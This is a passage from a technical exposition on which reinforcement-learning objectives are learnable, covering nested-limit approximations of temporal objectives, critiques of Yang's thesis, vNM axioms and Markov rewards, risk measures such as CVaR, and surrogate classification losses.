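Yang's main example is a robot that must reach the goal and then retrace its path to the start. If it first reaches the goal at step t, it must pass back through the same states in reverse order and finish at step 2t. LTL can't express this, because a finite automaton can't remember a path of arbitrary length. Suppose the robot waits at the start for some number of steps before it moves to the goal. After returning, it must spend the same number of steps there. An automaton with m states can't distinguish all waits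 of up to m + 1 steps, so it accepts some wrong returns or rejects some right ones. An ordinary program can store the path and compare it with the return, and "reach the goal and retrace the path within n steps" becomes the full objective as n grows. (Yang's code starts the comparison one step too early, at the goal itself, and so rejects correct returns. Starting it one step later fixes this.)

An objective that requires the robot to repeat the round trip forever needs two limits. In Yang's version, the robot must go on to reach the goal and retrace its path from every step of the trajectory. For each of the first n₁ steps, the program checks whether a round trip starting there is completed by step n₂. We first let n₂ go to infinity, so that every round trip has time to finish, and then n₁. In the opposite order, the program would check starting points later than n₂, find no completed trips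 there, and score every trajectory 0.

"Check the gauge infinitely often" has the same form. For each of the first n₁ steps, the program tests whether the robot checks the gauge between that step and step n₂. A single check between steps n₁ and n₂ passes all of these tests, so the approximation is "check the gauge at least once between steps n₁ and n₂".

A single limit of continuous objectives cannot express this objective. Suppose continuous objectives f₁, f₂, f₃, … converged to it on every trajectory. If the robot checks the gauge constantly, the true score is 1, so some fₙ exceeds 2/3. Because fₙ is continuous, there is a finite time after which it exceeds 2/3 whatever the robot does next. The robot then stops checking. If it never checked again, the true score would be 0, so some later fₘ would be below 1/3, and after a further finite time this would also hold whatever the robot did next.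 The robot then starts checking again, and the argument repeats. On the resulting trajectory, infinitely many of the objectives exceed 2/3 and infinitely many are below 1/3, so they don't converge, which contradicts the assumption.

| Objective | Approximation | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually reach the goal | Reach it within n steps | 1 |
| Reach the goal and retrace the path | Do so within n steps | 1 |
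| Keep the lowest reward ever received as high as possible | Lowest reward in the first n steps | 1 |
| Check the gauge infinitely often | At least one check between steps n₁ and n₂ | 2 |
| Keep the pole up forever from some point on | No fall between steps n₁ and n₂ | 2 |
| Repeat the round trip forever | From each of the first n₁ steps, complete one by step n₂ | 2 |
| Repeat the round trip forever from some point on | The same idea with three cutoffs | 3 |

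### Limit PAC-learnability

Fix a finite set Π of policies. An objective κ is limit PAC-learnable if there are PAC-learnable objectives κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … such that, for every policy in Π and every ε > 0,

P( |κₙ(w) − κ(w)| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞,

where w is the random trajectory that the policy produces. The approximations may be wrong on some trajectories, as long as those trajectories become improbable.

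Yang's definition lets the sequence depend on the environment. Taken literally, it implies that every objective is limit PAC-learnable if its expected score is well defined. For a policy drawn at random from Π and run in the environment, κₙ can be defined as the expected final score given the first n steps. Each κₙ depends on only those n steps, so it is PAC-learnable, and by a theorem of Paul Lévy the sequence converges to the true score with probability 1. But a designer would have to know the environment to calculate κₙ. The definition is useful only if the same sequence works in every environment, as it does in Yang's theorems.

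Yang then proves that learning the approximations eventually solves the original problem. Write Vₙ(π) for the value of policy π under κₙ and V(π) for its true value, and suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1. For any ε > 0,

|Vₙ(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε + P( |κₙ(w) − κ(w)| > ε ),

so each policy's value converges to its true value. Let eₙ be the largest error |Vₙ(π) − V(π)| over the policies in Π. Because Π is finite, eₙ also tends to zero. If the agent learns a policy π̂ within η of the best in Π under κₙ, the errors add up as they do when a continuous objective is cut at step H, so

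V(π̂) ≥ max V − η − 2eₙ.

Once eₙ is small enough, π̂ is nearly the best policy in Π for the true objective. Yang's proposition states only that the best values converge, but this inequality shows that the learned policies are good too.

To carry out this plan, the agent needs an algorithm that finds a nearly best policy within Π. Yang cites one that uses a generative model, but the agent only needs to be able to reset the environment, because it can then run every policy many times and compare average scores. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million deterministic memoryless policies. Running each one about 3,500 times, or 3.7 billion episodes in total, is enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best with probability 0.95. If the agent allows a failure probability of 1/2ⁿ at stage n, then with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

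For an LTL objective, a finite set of policies can still include an optimal one, since some optimal policy needs to remember only the state of the formula's automaton. But *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* already presents a method that learns such objectives in the limit. Yang's approach also covers objectives such as retracing a path, which no finite automaton can recognise.

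### How fast the cutoffs must grow

An objective with one limit is always limit PAC-learnable if its approximations are computable. They converge on every trajectory, and therefore also in probability.

With two limits, the designer has to combine n₁ and n₂ into a single sequence, and some combinations fail. If n₁ = n₂ = n, the approximation for the gauge becomes "check the gauge at step n". A robot that checks every ten steps then scores 1 for one value of n in ten and 0 for the rest. If n₁ stays fixed while n₂ grows, a robot scores 1 by checking once after step n₁ and never again. Yang proves that a combination works if n₁ and n₂/n₁ both go to infinity, as with n₁ = n and n₂ = n². With three limits, n, n² and n³ work.

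The general condition is that the inner approximation must be accurate enough for the outer one. For the gauge, the outer part reads n₁ yes-or-no answers, so all of them must be right with a probability that tends to 1. Let M be the longest expected wait for the next check from any state where the wait is finite. The answers then take at most (1 + M)n₁ steps on average to become right. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some answer is still wrong at step n₂ is at most

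(1 + M)n₁/n₂,

which is (1 + M)/n for the cutoffs n and n². The bound for repeated round trips has 2M in place of M, because the robot has to walk back as well.

The ratio condition is stricter than necessary. In a finite environment, the probability that a robot with finite memory goes L steps without checking the gauge and then checks it again later shrinks exponentially with L, so n₂ − n₁ only needs to go to infinity, as it does for n and n + √n. Yang's bound is also loose. If a robot checks the gauge with probability 0.001 at each step, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only from n ≈ 10,000 on, but the actual error is below 0.1 from n = 49 on.

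The approximations may not converge if the robot has unlimited memory. A robot that can count without limit could check the gauge at steps 2, 8, 512, 2²⁷ and so on, tripling the exponent each time. It checks infinitely often, but never between steps 10 and 100, or between steps 600 and 360,000. The approximations with cutoffs n and n² therefore keep returning to 0 and do not converge to the true score of 1.

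### Average reward

Yang gives two approximations for long-run average reward. The first takes the running averages after 1, 2, …, n steps and averages them. The second is the discounted total

(1 − γₙ)(r₀ + γₙr₁ + γₙ²r₂ + …)

for a sequence of discount factors γₙ. Each approximation is computable, so the agent can learn it.

The discount factors in Yang's thesis should tend to 1, as in γₙ = n/(n + 1). Yang instead lets them tend to 0, with γₙ = 1/(n + 1) as an example, so only the first reward counts in the limit. Suppose one policy earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing at first and 1 at every later step. At n = 99, Yang's example gives γ = 0.01 and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, which is the wrong order. The corrected sequence gives γ = 0.99 and reverses the scores. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yang correctly describes earlier work on average reward as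 letting the discount factor approach 1.

Yang presents average reward as an objective with one limit, but on some trajectories neither approximation converges. For example, if the robot receives rewards of 0 and 1 in alternating blocks, each ten times as long as the one before, the running averages oscillate forever. The lower limit of these averages is defined for every trajectory, but computing it takes two limits. We take the lowest running average between steps n₁ and n₂, then let n₂ go to infinity, and then n₁. Learning needs only one limit if the policies have finite memory, because the averages then converge with probability 1, which is enough for limit PAC-learnability.

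### Do finitely many limits cover every objective?

Borel objectives are the functions we can build from continuous ones by repeatedly taking limits. Yang claims that finitely many nested limits of a computable function can represent every Borel objective, except those that depend on an uncomputable constant. To prove this, Yang first writes a Borel objective as finitely many nested limits of continuous functions, then replaces each continuous function with a computable one that may use a constant.

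The first step is wrong. Yang attributes it to Alexander Kechris's textbook on descriptive set theory, the study of how complicated definable sets are. But the relevant theorem, due to Lebesgue and Hausdorff, sets no finite bound on the number of limits. *Borel sets and functions* states the theorem this way: the Borel functions are the smallest class that contains the continuous functions and all limits of its own members. Functions that need k nested limits form the k-th Baire class. Beyond all the finite classes are further ones, starting with limits of functions taken from higher and higher finite classes, and the same text shows that these contain new functions.

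We can build a Borel objective that no finite number of limits represents. Suppose the agent chooses a number k by taking action a k times and then action b. Its later actions are 0s and 1s that fill in a table with k indices. The trajectory scores 1 if, for every n₁, there is an n₂ such that for every n₃, and so on up to n_k, the entry at (n₁, …, n_k) is 1. For each k, this condition needs k limits. If K limits were enough for the whole objective, they would also be enough for the trajectories with k = K + 1, but those need K + 1 limits. Using an uncomputable constant doesn't help, because each approximation is still a continuous function of the trajectory once the constant is fixed.

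Yang's theorem holds for objectives in the finite Baire classes, which include every objective in the thesis. Finkel (2010), in *On Omega Context Free Languages which are Borel Sets of Infinite Rank*, recalls that every set of trajectories a finite automaton can recognise is a logical combination of sets of the "infinitely often" type. Two limits are therefore enough for all of LTL. They are also enough for deterministic automata with a stack, which can check the retrace objective by storing each state on the way out and removing it on the way back.

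Two limits may not be enough, however, for an automaton with a stack that can also guess. Finkel constructs such automata that recognise Borel sets outside every finite level, and had shown earlier that some recognise sets that are not Borel. *An omega-Power of a Finitary Language* (2008) describes another set outside the finite levels, made up of the sequences that can be split into infinitely many words from one fixed list. A simple program can decide which words are on the list. So even objectives with short, exact descriptions can fall outside Yang's representation, although none of these examples resembles a realistic task for a robot.

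### Infinite sets of policies

Yang also claims, again wrongly, that the guarantee extends from finite sets of policies to compact ones, given a suitable learning algorithm. A compact set can be infinite, but every sequence of policies in it has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set.

Suppose there is one state and three actions, a, b and c. The true objective is 1/2 if the first action is a and 0 otherwise. The n-th approximation, for n ≥ 2, adds 1 if the trajectory starts with b and first takes c at step n. Each trajectory first takes c at no more than one step, so at most one approximation differs from the true objective on it, and the approximations converge to the true objective on every trajectory. But an optimal policy for the n-th approximation takes b before step n and c at step n. It scores 1 on that approximation and 0 on the true objective, while taking a first would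 earn 1/2 on the true objective.

The policies "take b until step n, then c", together with "always take b" and "always take a", form a compact set. Each policy's value converges, but the largest error eₙ is 1 for every n, because a different policy is badly overrated for each n. The proof for finite sets fails at this point. Uncomputability does not cause the failure, since the true objective depends only on the first action.

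This example needs policies that can count to any n. Yang's example of a compact class is random policies with finite memory, and these can fail too. Suppose the objective is "always stay safe" and the robot takes an unsafe action with probability q at each step. If q is 1/n², the robot stays safe for n steps with probability at least 1 − 1/n, but it will eventually be unsafe with probability 1. Reducing the learning error doesn't solve the problem, because any positive error still allows some q above zero. The guarantee holds only if the largest error over the set tends to zero, which compactness doesn't ensure.

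For some objectives, the agent doesn't need to restrict its policies. The n-step versions of "eventually reach the goal" and "reach the goal and retrace the path" never score a trajectory too high, because later steps can't undo a success. If π̂ is within η of the best policy for the n-step version, its true value is at least the best n-step value minus η. As n grows, the best n-step value rises to the best true value, even when policies can have unlimited memory. The n-step version of "always stay safe" can score a trajectory too high because it ignores everything after step n. A policy that stays safe for n steps and then becomes unsafe gets the highest possible score.

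### Learning without knowing when to stop

The agent doesn't know which n is large enough. Suppose one policy checks the gauge with probability p at each step, so it is certain to check infinitely often. Another has a 50% chance of checking constantly and otherwise never checks. With cutoffs n and n², the first policy scores higher under the approximation from n = 27 on if p is 0.001, but only from n = 834 on if p is 10⁻⁶. For smaller n, the agent learns the policy that fails half the time.

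No stopping rule can solve this problem in every environment, because an agent can't distinguish a button that never works from one that rarely does. If the agent eventually stops in the room with two buttons when neither works, it will usually also stop too early when the buttons work only very rarely.

Learning theory has studied guarantees of this kind since at least 1967, when Mark Gold introduced the framework described in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025). A learner sees more and more examples of an unknown function and revises its hypothesis as it goes. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes, but nobody knows in advance when it will make the last one. Gold proved that no algorithm can learn every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even in this weak sense.

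The guarantee rules out one kind of failure. A robot with a badly chosen water penalty will keep doing the wrong thing however much data it collects, whereas one that works through a suitable sequence of approximations will eventually stop making that mistake. But the guarantee doesn't cover how good the policy is at any particular time, so a designer can't use it to decide when a robot is safe to use.

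The designer does have a PAC guarantee for each approximation. After stage 100 of the gauge problem, the robot very probably has a policy that is nearly the best in Π for checking the gauge at least once between steps 100 and 10,000. If the robot only has to work for 10,000 steps, the designer can decide whether this guarantee is good enough.

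## Which preferences over outcomes can be turned into a learnable reward?

Every objective so far assigns each trajectory a score. Designers often start with something less exact, such as preferring a late parcel to a collision, or a sure delivery to a gamble. Since the 1940s, decision theorists have known the conditions under which such preferences amount to maximising an expected score. One of these conditions is also called continuity, but it concerns small changes in probability rather than late changes in a trajectory, so a preference can satisfy it and still be impossible to learn.

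### Two kinds of continuity

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Every policy produces one, since it gives each trajectory some probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) proved that, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, a preference ranks lotteries by the expected value of some score u exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state them roughly as follows:

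- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Maximising any expected score satisfies all four vNM axioms. For the objective "eventually reach the goal", suppose A reaches the goal with certainty, B with probability 0.3 and C never. A lottery that gives A with probability 0.3 and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. Changing the probability of success by one in a million changes the value by the same amount. But two trajectories that agree for a million steps can still score 0 and 1, so the objective satisfies the vNM continuity axiom without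 being continuous in the trajectory. The axioms therefore don't determine whether an objective is learnable.

Strict priorities violate the vNM axiom even when the scores behind them are continuous in the trajectory. Suppose a delivery robot must minimise its chance of a collision within 100 steps, and the number of parcels it delivers in that time matters only as a tie-breaker. Policy A is safe with probability 0.99 and delivers one parcel, B is equally safe and delivers ten, and C is certain to be safe and delivers none. C is therefore better than B, which is better than A. Any mixture of A and C that includes some chance of C is safer than B, and so better. With no chance of C, the mixture is just A, which is worse than B. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as B. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup,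 2023) uses this argument to show that no reward can express a tie-breaking rule of this kind.

No agent can follow such a priority exactly from samples, because parcels count only if two collision risks are exactly equal, and estimates can't distinguish equal risks from nearly equal ones. Allowing a small tolerance solves this. If both scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a generative model lets the agent estimate them to within η for every policy at once, using a calculable number of samples. The agent then considers all policies whose estimated safety is within 2η of the highest estimate and picks the one with the best estimated parcel score. The safest policies all qualify, so the chosen policy's parcel score is at most 2η below the best among them. Its safety is at most 4η below the maximum, and the designer has to accept that the robot may trade this much safety for parcels.

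Another option is to add the scores, giving parcels a very small weight. In any one environment, a small enough weight works, because there are finitely many deterministic ways to act for 100 steps, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them. But how small the weight must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as the right water penalty did.

A limit on risk violates independence. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible with a collision risk of at most 5%. A plan that delivers one parcel with no risk is then preferred to one that delivers ten parcels with a 10% risk. If a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at home, the risky plan's collision risk falls to 5%, which meets the limit. It now delivers five parcels on average, while the safe plan delivers half a parcel, so the risky plan is preferred. Bowling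 and colleagues make the same point about constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If the four axioms hold, such a reward is easy to construct. At each step, the agent receives the change in u since the previous step, so its rewards add up to its score. But each reward may depend on the whole history.

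A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories g and h multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t, g) − u(t, h) = γ(t) · [u(g) − u(h)].

If h is the empty history, with a score of 0, and we write r(t) for the score of t alone, this becomes

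u(t, g) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(g).

This is the usual discounted sum, except that each transition has its own discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies the five axioms exactly when such an r and γ exist, and formalised the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The objective "eventually reach the goal" satisfies all five axioms and can be expressed as a Markov reward, but no algorithm can learn it. The reward is 1 at the goal, where the discount factor is 0 so that nothing afterwards counts. Everywhere else, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 1.

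The discount factors determine which of these rewards are learnable. Suppose there are finitely many transitions and every γ(t) is below 1, and let g be the largest γ(t). The scores of two trajectories that share their first H steps differ by at most a constant times g^H, so the objective is continuous and therefore learnable.

Suppose some transition t has γ(t) = 1 and scores are bounded. Then r(t) must be 0, because otherwise repeating t would make the total grow without limit. Repeating t therefore doesn't change the score of what follows, so the difference in score between two continuations stays the same however many repetitions come first. Unless all trajectories score the same, we can rebuild the two-button room so that every press counts as t and the exits lead to continuations with different scores. The earlier impossibility proof then applies.

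Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank all lotteries the same way. Under the vNM theorem, their scores then differ only by an added constant and a positive factor. The factor changes how large an error of ε is, since 0.1 cents is a hundred times less than 0.1 euros, but it doesn't affect learnability because a PAC guarantee covers every ε.

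### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) first defines a task as a list of acceptable deterministic, memoryless policies for a known environment. A Markov reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all others are worse. The paper also considers tasks defined by rankings of policies or of fixed-length trajectories, and it gives examples of all three kinds of task that no Markov reward can express.

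One example is a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but must then always move that way. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because the two policies take different actions there. For discounted reward, any policy that combines optimal actions is optimal, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too. Bowling and colleagues point out that this task violates temporal γ-indifference, because the first action determines which second action is better.

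These tasks need memory, but they can still be learnable. A reward machine can record the robot's first direction and check whether the robot keeps to it. If the task lasts 15 steps, the resulting objective is continuous and computable.

| Preference | Satisfies vNM continuity? | Continuous in the trajectory? | Markov reward? | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
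| "Eventually reach the goal" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Move in one direction for 15 steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fewest collisions in 100 steps, then most parcels | No | Yes, for each score | No | Only with a tolerance |

When a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds it in polynomial time. The reward must give all acceptable policies equal value, and give a lower value to every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. These conditions are linear in the rewards, because a policy's value is the sum of all rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. The algorithm also maximizes the gap in value between the two groups. This helps an agent that learns from samples, because an ε-optimal deterministic policy is certain to be acceptable only if ε is smaller than the gap.

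The method requires the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent is in may therefore have no single reward that works. Tasks don't have to be contrived to lack a suitable reward. In experiments with small environments and 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, nearly every setting included some sets with no suitable reward. The proportion of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

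*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which Markov rewards with a fixed discount rate can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what is possible. For example, a designer may want a robot always to be able to return to its dock, whether or not it does. No score of trajectories can capture this, because the same trajectory can occur in an environment where return is possible and in one where it isn't. Learning is also difficult, since no number of failed attempts to open a door proves that it can never open.

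### When is there a best policy?

Some objectives have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent scores 1 − 1/(t + 1) for stopping at step t and 0 for never stopping. Stopping at step 9 scores 0.9 and stopping at step 99 scores 0.99. Stopping one step later always scores higher, but an agent that always waits scores 0. This preference satisfies the vNM axioms because it ranks policies by expected score. It has no optimal policy because the score is discontinuous at the trajectory that never stops. If never stopping scored 1, the objective would be continuous and never stopping would be optimal.

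With finitely many states and actions, a continuous objective always has an optimal policy. To prove this, we start with a sequence of policies whose values approach the optimum. A policy consists of action probabilities for each finite history, and there are countably many histories, so we can pick a subsequence in which all these probabilities converge. If we cut the objective off at step H, a policy's value depends on only finitely many of these probabilities, so the cut-off values converge to that of the limiting policy. We can make the effect of the cutoff on every policy's value arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough H, so the limiting policy achieves the optimum.

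A PAC guarantee doesn't require an optimal policy to exist. If the stop action always works, "stop at step 99" is 0.01-optimal in every environment, so the agent can learn the stopping objective without any samples. "Eventually reach the goal" has an optimal policy in every finite MDP, but no algorithm can learn it.

Colaço Carr and colleagues study when optimal policies exist for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in environments that may depend on the whole history. They drop vNM continuity and replace independence with a weaker condition called consistency. Consistency requires that if A is no better than B, mixing both with the same third lottery doesn't make A's mixture better than B's, though it may make them equally good. Completeness, transitivity and consistency together guarantee that a deterministic optimal policy exists. The agent can find it by working backwards from the last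 step and choosing the best action after each history. Consistency ensures that improving what happens after one history never makes the whole plan worse. The rule that puts safety first and parcels second therefore has an optimal policy, even though no reward expresses it.

Completeness and transitivity alone are not enough. In rough outline, Colaço Carr and colleagues give a counterexample in which, before a coin toss, the agent prefers plans with as few button presses as possible, but once the coin has landed heads, it prefers as many as possible. Their definition requires an optimal policy to be best from every history that can occur, and no policy is best both before the toss and after heads.

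### Must a preference be computable?

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against treating a rational agent's preferences as a computable function of complete descriptions of the world. Computable functions must be continuous, which rules out some preferences that seem reasonable. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 for pushing a button at any time and −10 for never pushing it. This utility function is the "eventually reach the goal" objective with different numbers, so it is not computable.

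Demski's alternative is Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, which assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "I push the button today", and doesn't need to refer to complete worlds. The agent only has to update its expectations over time. Suppose it assigns probability 2^(−(t+1)) to first pushing the button at step t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves a probability of 1/2 for never pushing. The expected value is then 0. After three steps without a push, the probability of ever pushing falls to 1/9 and the expected value to about −7.8. A program can calculate all these numbers, although it can't calculate the score of every complete history.

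In the discussion below Demski's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that agents need uncomputable preferences and objects that discontinuous preferences may have no optimal policy. Demski replies that the agent could aim for a bounded loss, and that a theory shouldn't rule out preferences people may have. Kosoy also points out that the expected values may be uncomputable. For example, suppose a randomly chosen program runs, and the button gets pushed if and when the program halts. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of events, but the probability that the button ever gets pushed is Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable.

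Another commenter, zulupineapple, suggests using only two outcomes, "pushed" and "never pushed", which makes the score trivial to compute. Demski answers that the agent can't observe either outcome directly if the button remains unpushed. The agent sees only whether a push has happened so far.

Assigning values to events doesn't make the button objective PAC-learnable. The two-button proof uses only each policy's probability of success, so it holds however the agent represents its preferences. A prior belief about how often exits open helps, but it gives a guarantee only on average over the environments the agent considers likely, not in each environment as PAC learning requires.

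### Medians and the average of the worst cases

Some designers care about more than the expected score, for example because they want to avoid very bad results. Their criterion may be unlearnable even if the score depends on only a single step.

Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 1/2 + η and another pays 1 with probability 1/2 − η. Otherwise they pay 0. The median payout is 1 for the first arm and 0 for the second, however small η is, while the means differ by only 2η. An agent that maximises the median must find out which arm is better. To be right 90% of the time, it needs about 0.41/η² pulls, or 410,000 if η is 0.001. For any fixed number of pulls, a small enough η leaves the agent doing little better than guessing. Choosing between the arms at random doesn't help, because the median is 1 only if the agent favours the better arm. So no bound on the number of samples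 needed to maximise the median can be independent of η. For the mean, either arm is ε-optimal once 2η is at most ε.

The median depends on one point of the distribution, so a tiny change in probability can make it jump. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging over a range of points. At level α, it is the average score in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1/2, the better arm has a CVaR of 2η, because a fraction 2η of its worst half consists of payouts of 1, and the other arm has a CVaR of 0.

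The Wasserstein distance measures this difference as the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. For the two arms, it is 2η. A criterion is Lipschitz with constant L if it changes by at most L times this distance. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that quantiles, such as the median, are not even continuous in this distance. CVaR is Lipschitz with constant 1/α.

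Every Lipschitz criterion is learnable for a continuous objective if we define ε-optimality by the criterion instead of the mean. Suppose the criterion is Lipschitz with constant L, scores lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has estimated the environment with a one-step error of at most θ. By the side-by-side comparison used earlier, a policy's score distributions over H steps in the true and estimated environments are at most Hθ apart, so the criterion differs by at most LHθ. The agent therefore needs estimates L times as accurate, which takes L² times as many samples. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions would need about 4 × 10⁹ transitions instead of 4 × 10⁷. The horizon stays the same, because changing every score by at most a given amount changes the average of the worst tenth by at most that amount.

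A penalty on variance is also Lipschitz when scores are bounded, but the agent may need memory to act optimally under it. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the agent should add the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to temporal γ-indifference and solve it by enlarging the state. But variance penalties also violate independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet a fair coin flip between them is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0.

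### Planning for a risk measure

Even with a perfect model, planning for CVaR is harder than planning for the mean. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin and receives a reward of 1 on tails. On heads, it chooses between a certain reward of 0.4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. After heads, the certain reward has the higher CVaR at α = 1/2 (0.4 versus 0). But over the whole game, the gamble has the higher CVaR (0.5 versus 0.4), because half of the worst 50% of outcomes then give 1. An agent that plans backwards from the last step, maximizing CVaR at each step, therefore chooses the wrong option.

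Marthe and colleagues determined which criteria avoid this problem for undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Backward planning requires that mixing in the same third lottery never reverse a preference, and that rewards already collected never do so either. Among criteria that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance, only the mean and the exponential utilities

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λR)]

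meet both requirements, up to changes of scale that preserve the ranking. Here R is the total reward, and a positive λ favours risk while a negative one avoids it. Rewards already collected don't matter because a fixed amount c only multiplies e^(λR) by e^(λc). Knowing the full distribution of future rewards at every step doesn't enlarge this list.

Keeping track of past rewards does. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total, the "stock", to the state. It starts at a number the designer chooses, and after each reward r it changes from c to (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this idea for CVaR in 2011. It works because

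CVaR at level α = max over c of { c − E[max(c − X, 0)]/α },

where X is the score. For each fixed c, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected score, which penalises shortfalls below c. In the coin game, c = 1 gives 0.4 for the certain payment and 0.5 for the gamble. After heads, this new score averages −0.2 for the certain payment and 0 for the gamble, so backward planning now makes the right choice.

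Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that planning with the stock works for a fixed number of steps if the criterion meets two conditions. First, if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must also be at least as good from a randomly chosen starting point. Second, multiplying all totals by γ must never reverse a preference. If either condition fails, there is an environment where planning one step at a time can choose a suboptimal policy. For discounted rewards without a deadline, the two conditions are not enough, but they are with the Lipschitz condition added. It is not known whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary.

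CVaR and the expected distance from a target total meet all three conditions. The expected squared distance from a target isn't Lipschitz, because the slope of the square grows without limit, so the theorem covers it only for a fixed number of steps. It is still learnable when rewards are bounded and discounted, because the totals then stay within a range on which the square is Lipschitz. Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network agent, DηN, that uses the stock. After a single training run, it could finish games of Pong with various scores that the user set through the initial stock.

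The probability that the discounted total exceeds 0 meets the first two conditions but is not Lipschitz. In a counterexample from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can either wait and receive nothing, or take a reward of 1 and finish. Taking the reward later is just as good under this criterion, because any positive total counts fully. A planner that expects to take the reward at the next step can therefore choose to wait now, and can repeat that choice at every step without ever collecting the reward. The criterion is again "eventually reach the goal", with the reward as the goal.

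## What is guaranteed when the reward is itself learned from data?

So far, the designer has known the objective, or at least the preferences behind it. Many designers instead collect judgements from people, fit a reward function to them, and let an agent maximise the fitted reward. The earlier theorems apply to the fitted reward, so the agent can find a nearly optimal policy for it. That policy's value under the true reward depends on where the fitted reward is wrong and how often the policy ends up there.

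Classification is a simpler case of the same problem. A classifier also minimises one measure of error in place of another, but its predictions don't affect which inputs it receives.

### Surrogate losses

A binary classifier gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Its 0–1 error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. This error is hard to minimise directly because a small change in the scores usually changes no predictions, so the learner gets no signal about how to improve. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that the problem is computationally intractable for many classes of functions.

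Learners therefore minimise the average of a surrogate loss φ(m), where the margin m is the true label times the score. The margin is positive when the prediction is right. Common choices are the exponential loss e^(−m), the hinge loss max(1 − m, 0) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). All three are convex, so standard optimisation methods work well when the score is linear in the classifier's parameters.

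Suppose an input has the label +1 with probability p. A score of s then has the expected surrogate loss

pφ(s) + (1 − p)φ(−s).

The loss φ is calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, restricting the learner to scores that don't favour the more likely label raises the lowest achievable loss. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex φ is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at 0. One of their examples fails this condition because it has a kink at 0, where φ(m) changes from e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 to e^(−m) for m > 0. For any p between 1/3 and 2/3, the best score under this loss is exactly 0, which doesn't indicate which label is more likely.

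Their main theorem bounds the excess 0–1 error of any classifier, meaning the amount by which it exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve:

ψ(excess 0–1 error) ≤ excess surrogate loss.

If φ is calibrated, ψ(θ) is positive for every θ > 0, so a learner that drives the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the 0–1 error to its minimum, a property called consistency.

For the exponential loss, we can calculate ψ by hand. The expected loss pe^(−s) + (1 − p)e^s is lowest at s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where it equals 2√(p(1 − p)). A score with the wrong sign costs at least 1, the loss at s = 0. A wrong prediction on this input therefore adds θ = |2p − 1| to the conditional 0–1 error and at least

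1 − 2√(p(1 − p)) = 1 − √(1 − θ²)

to the conditional surrogate loss. The right-hand side is a convex function of θ, so by Jensen's inequality the same relation holds between the averages over all inputs. Hence ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

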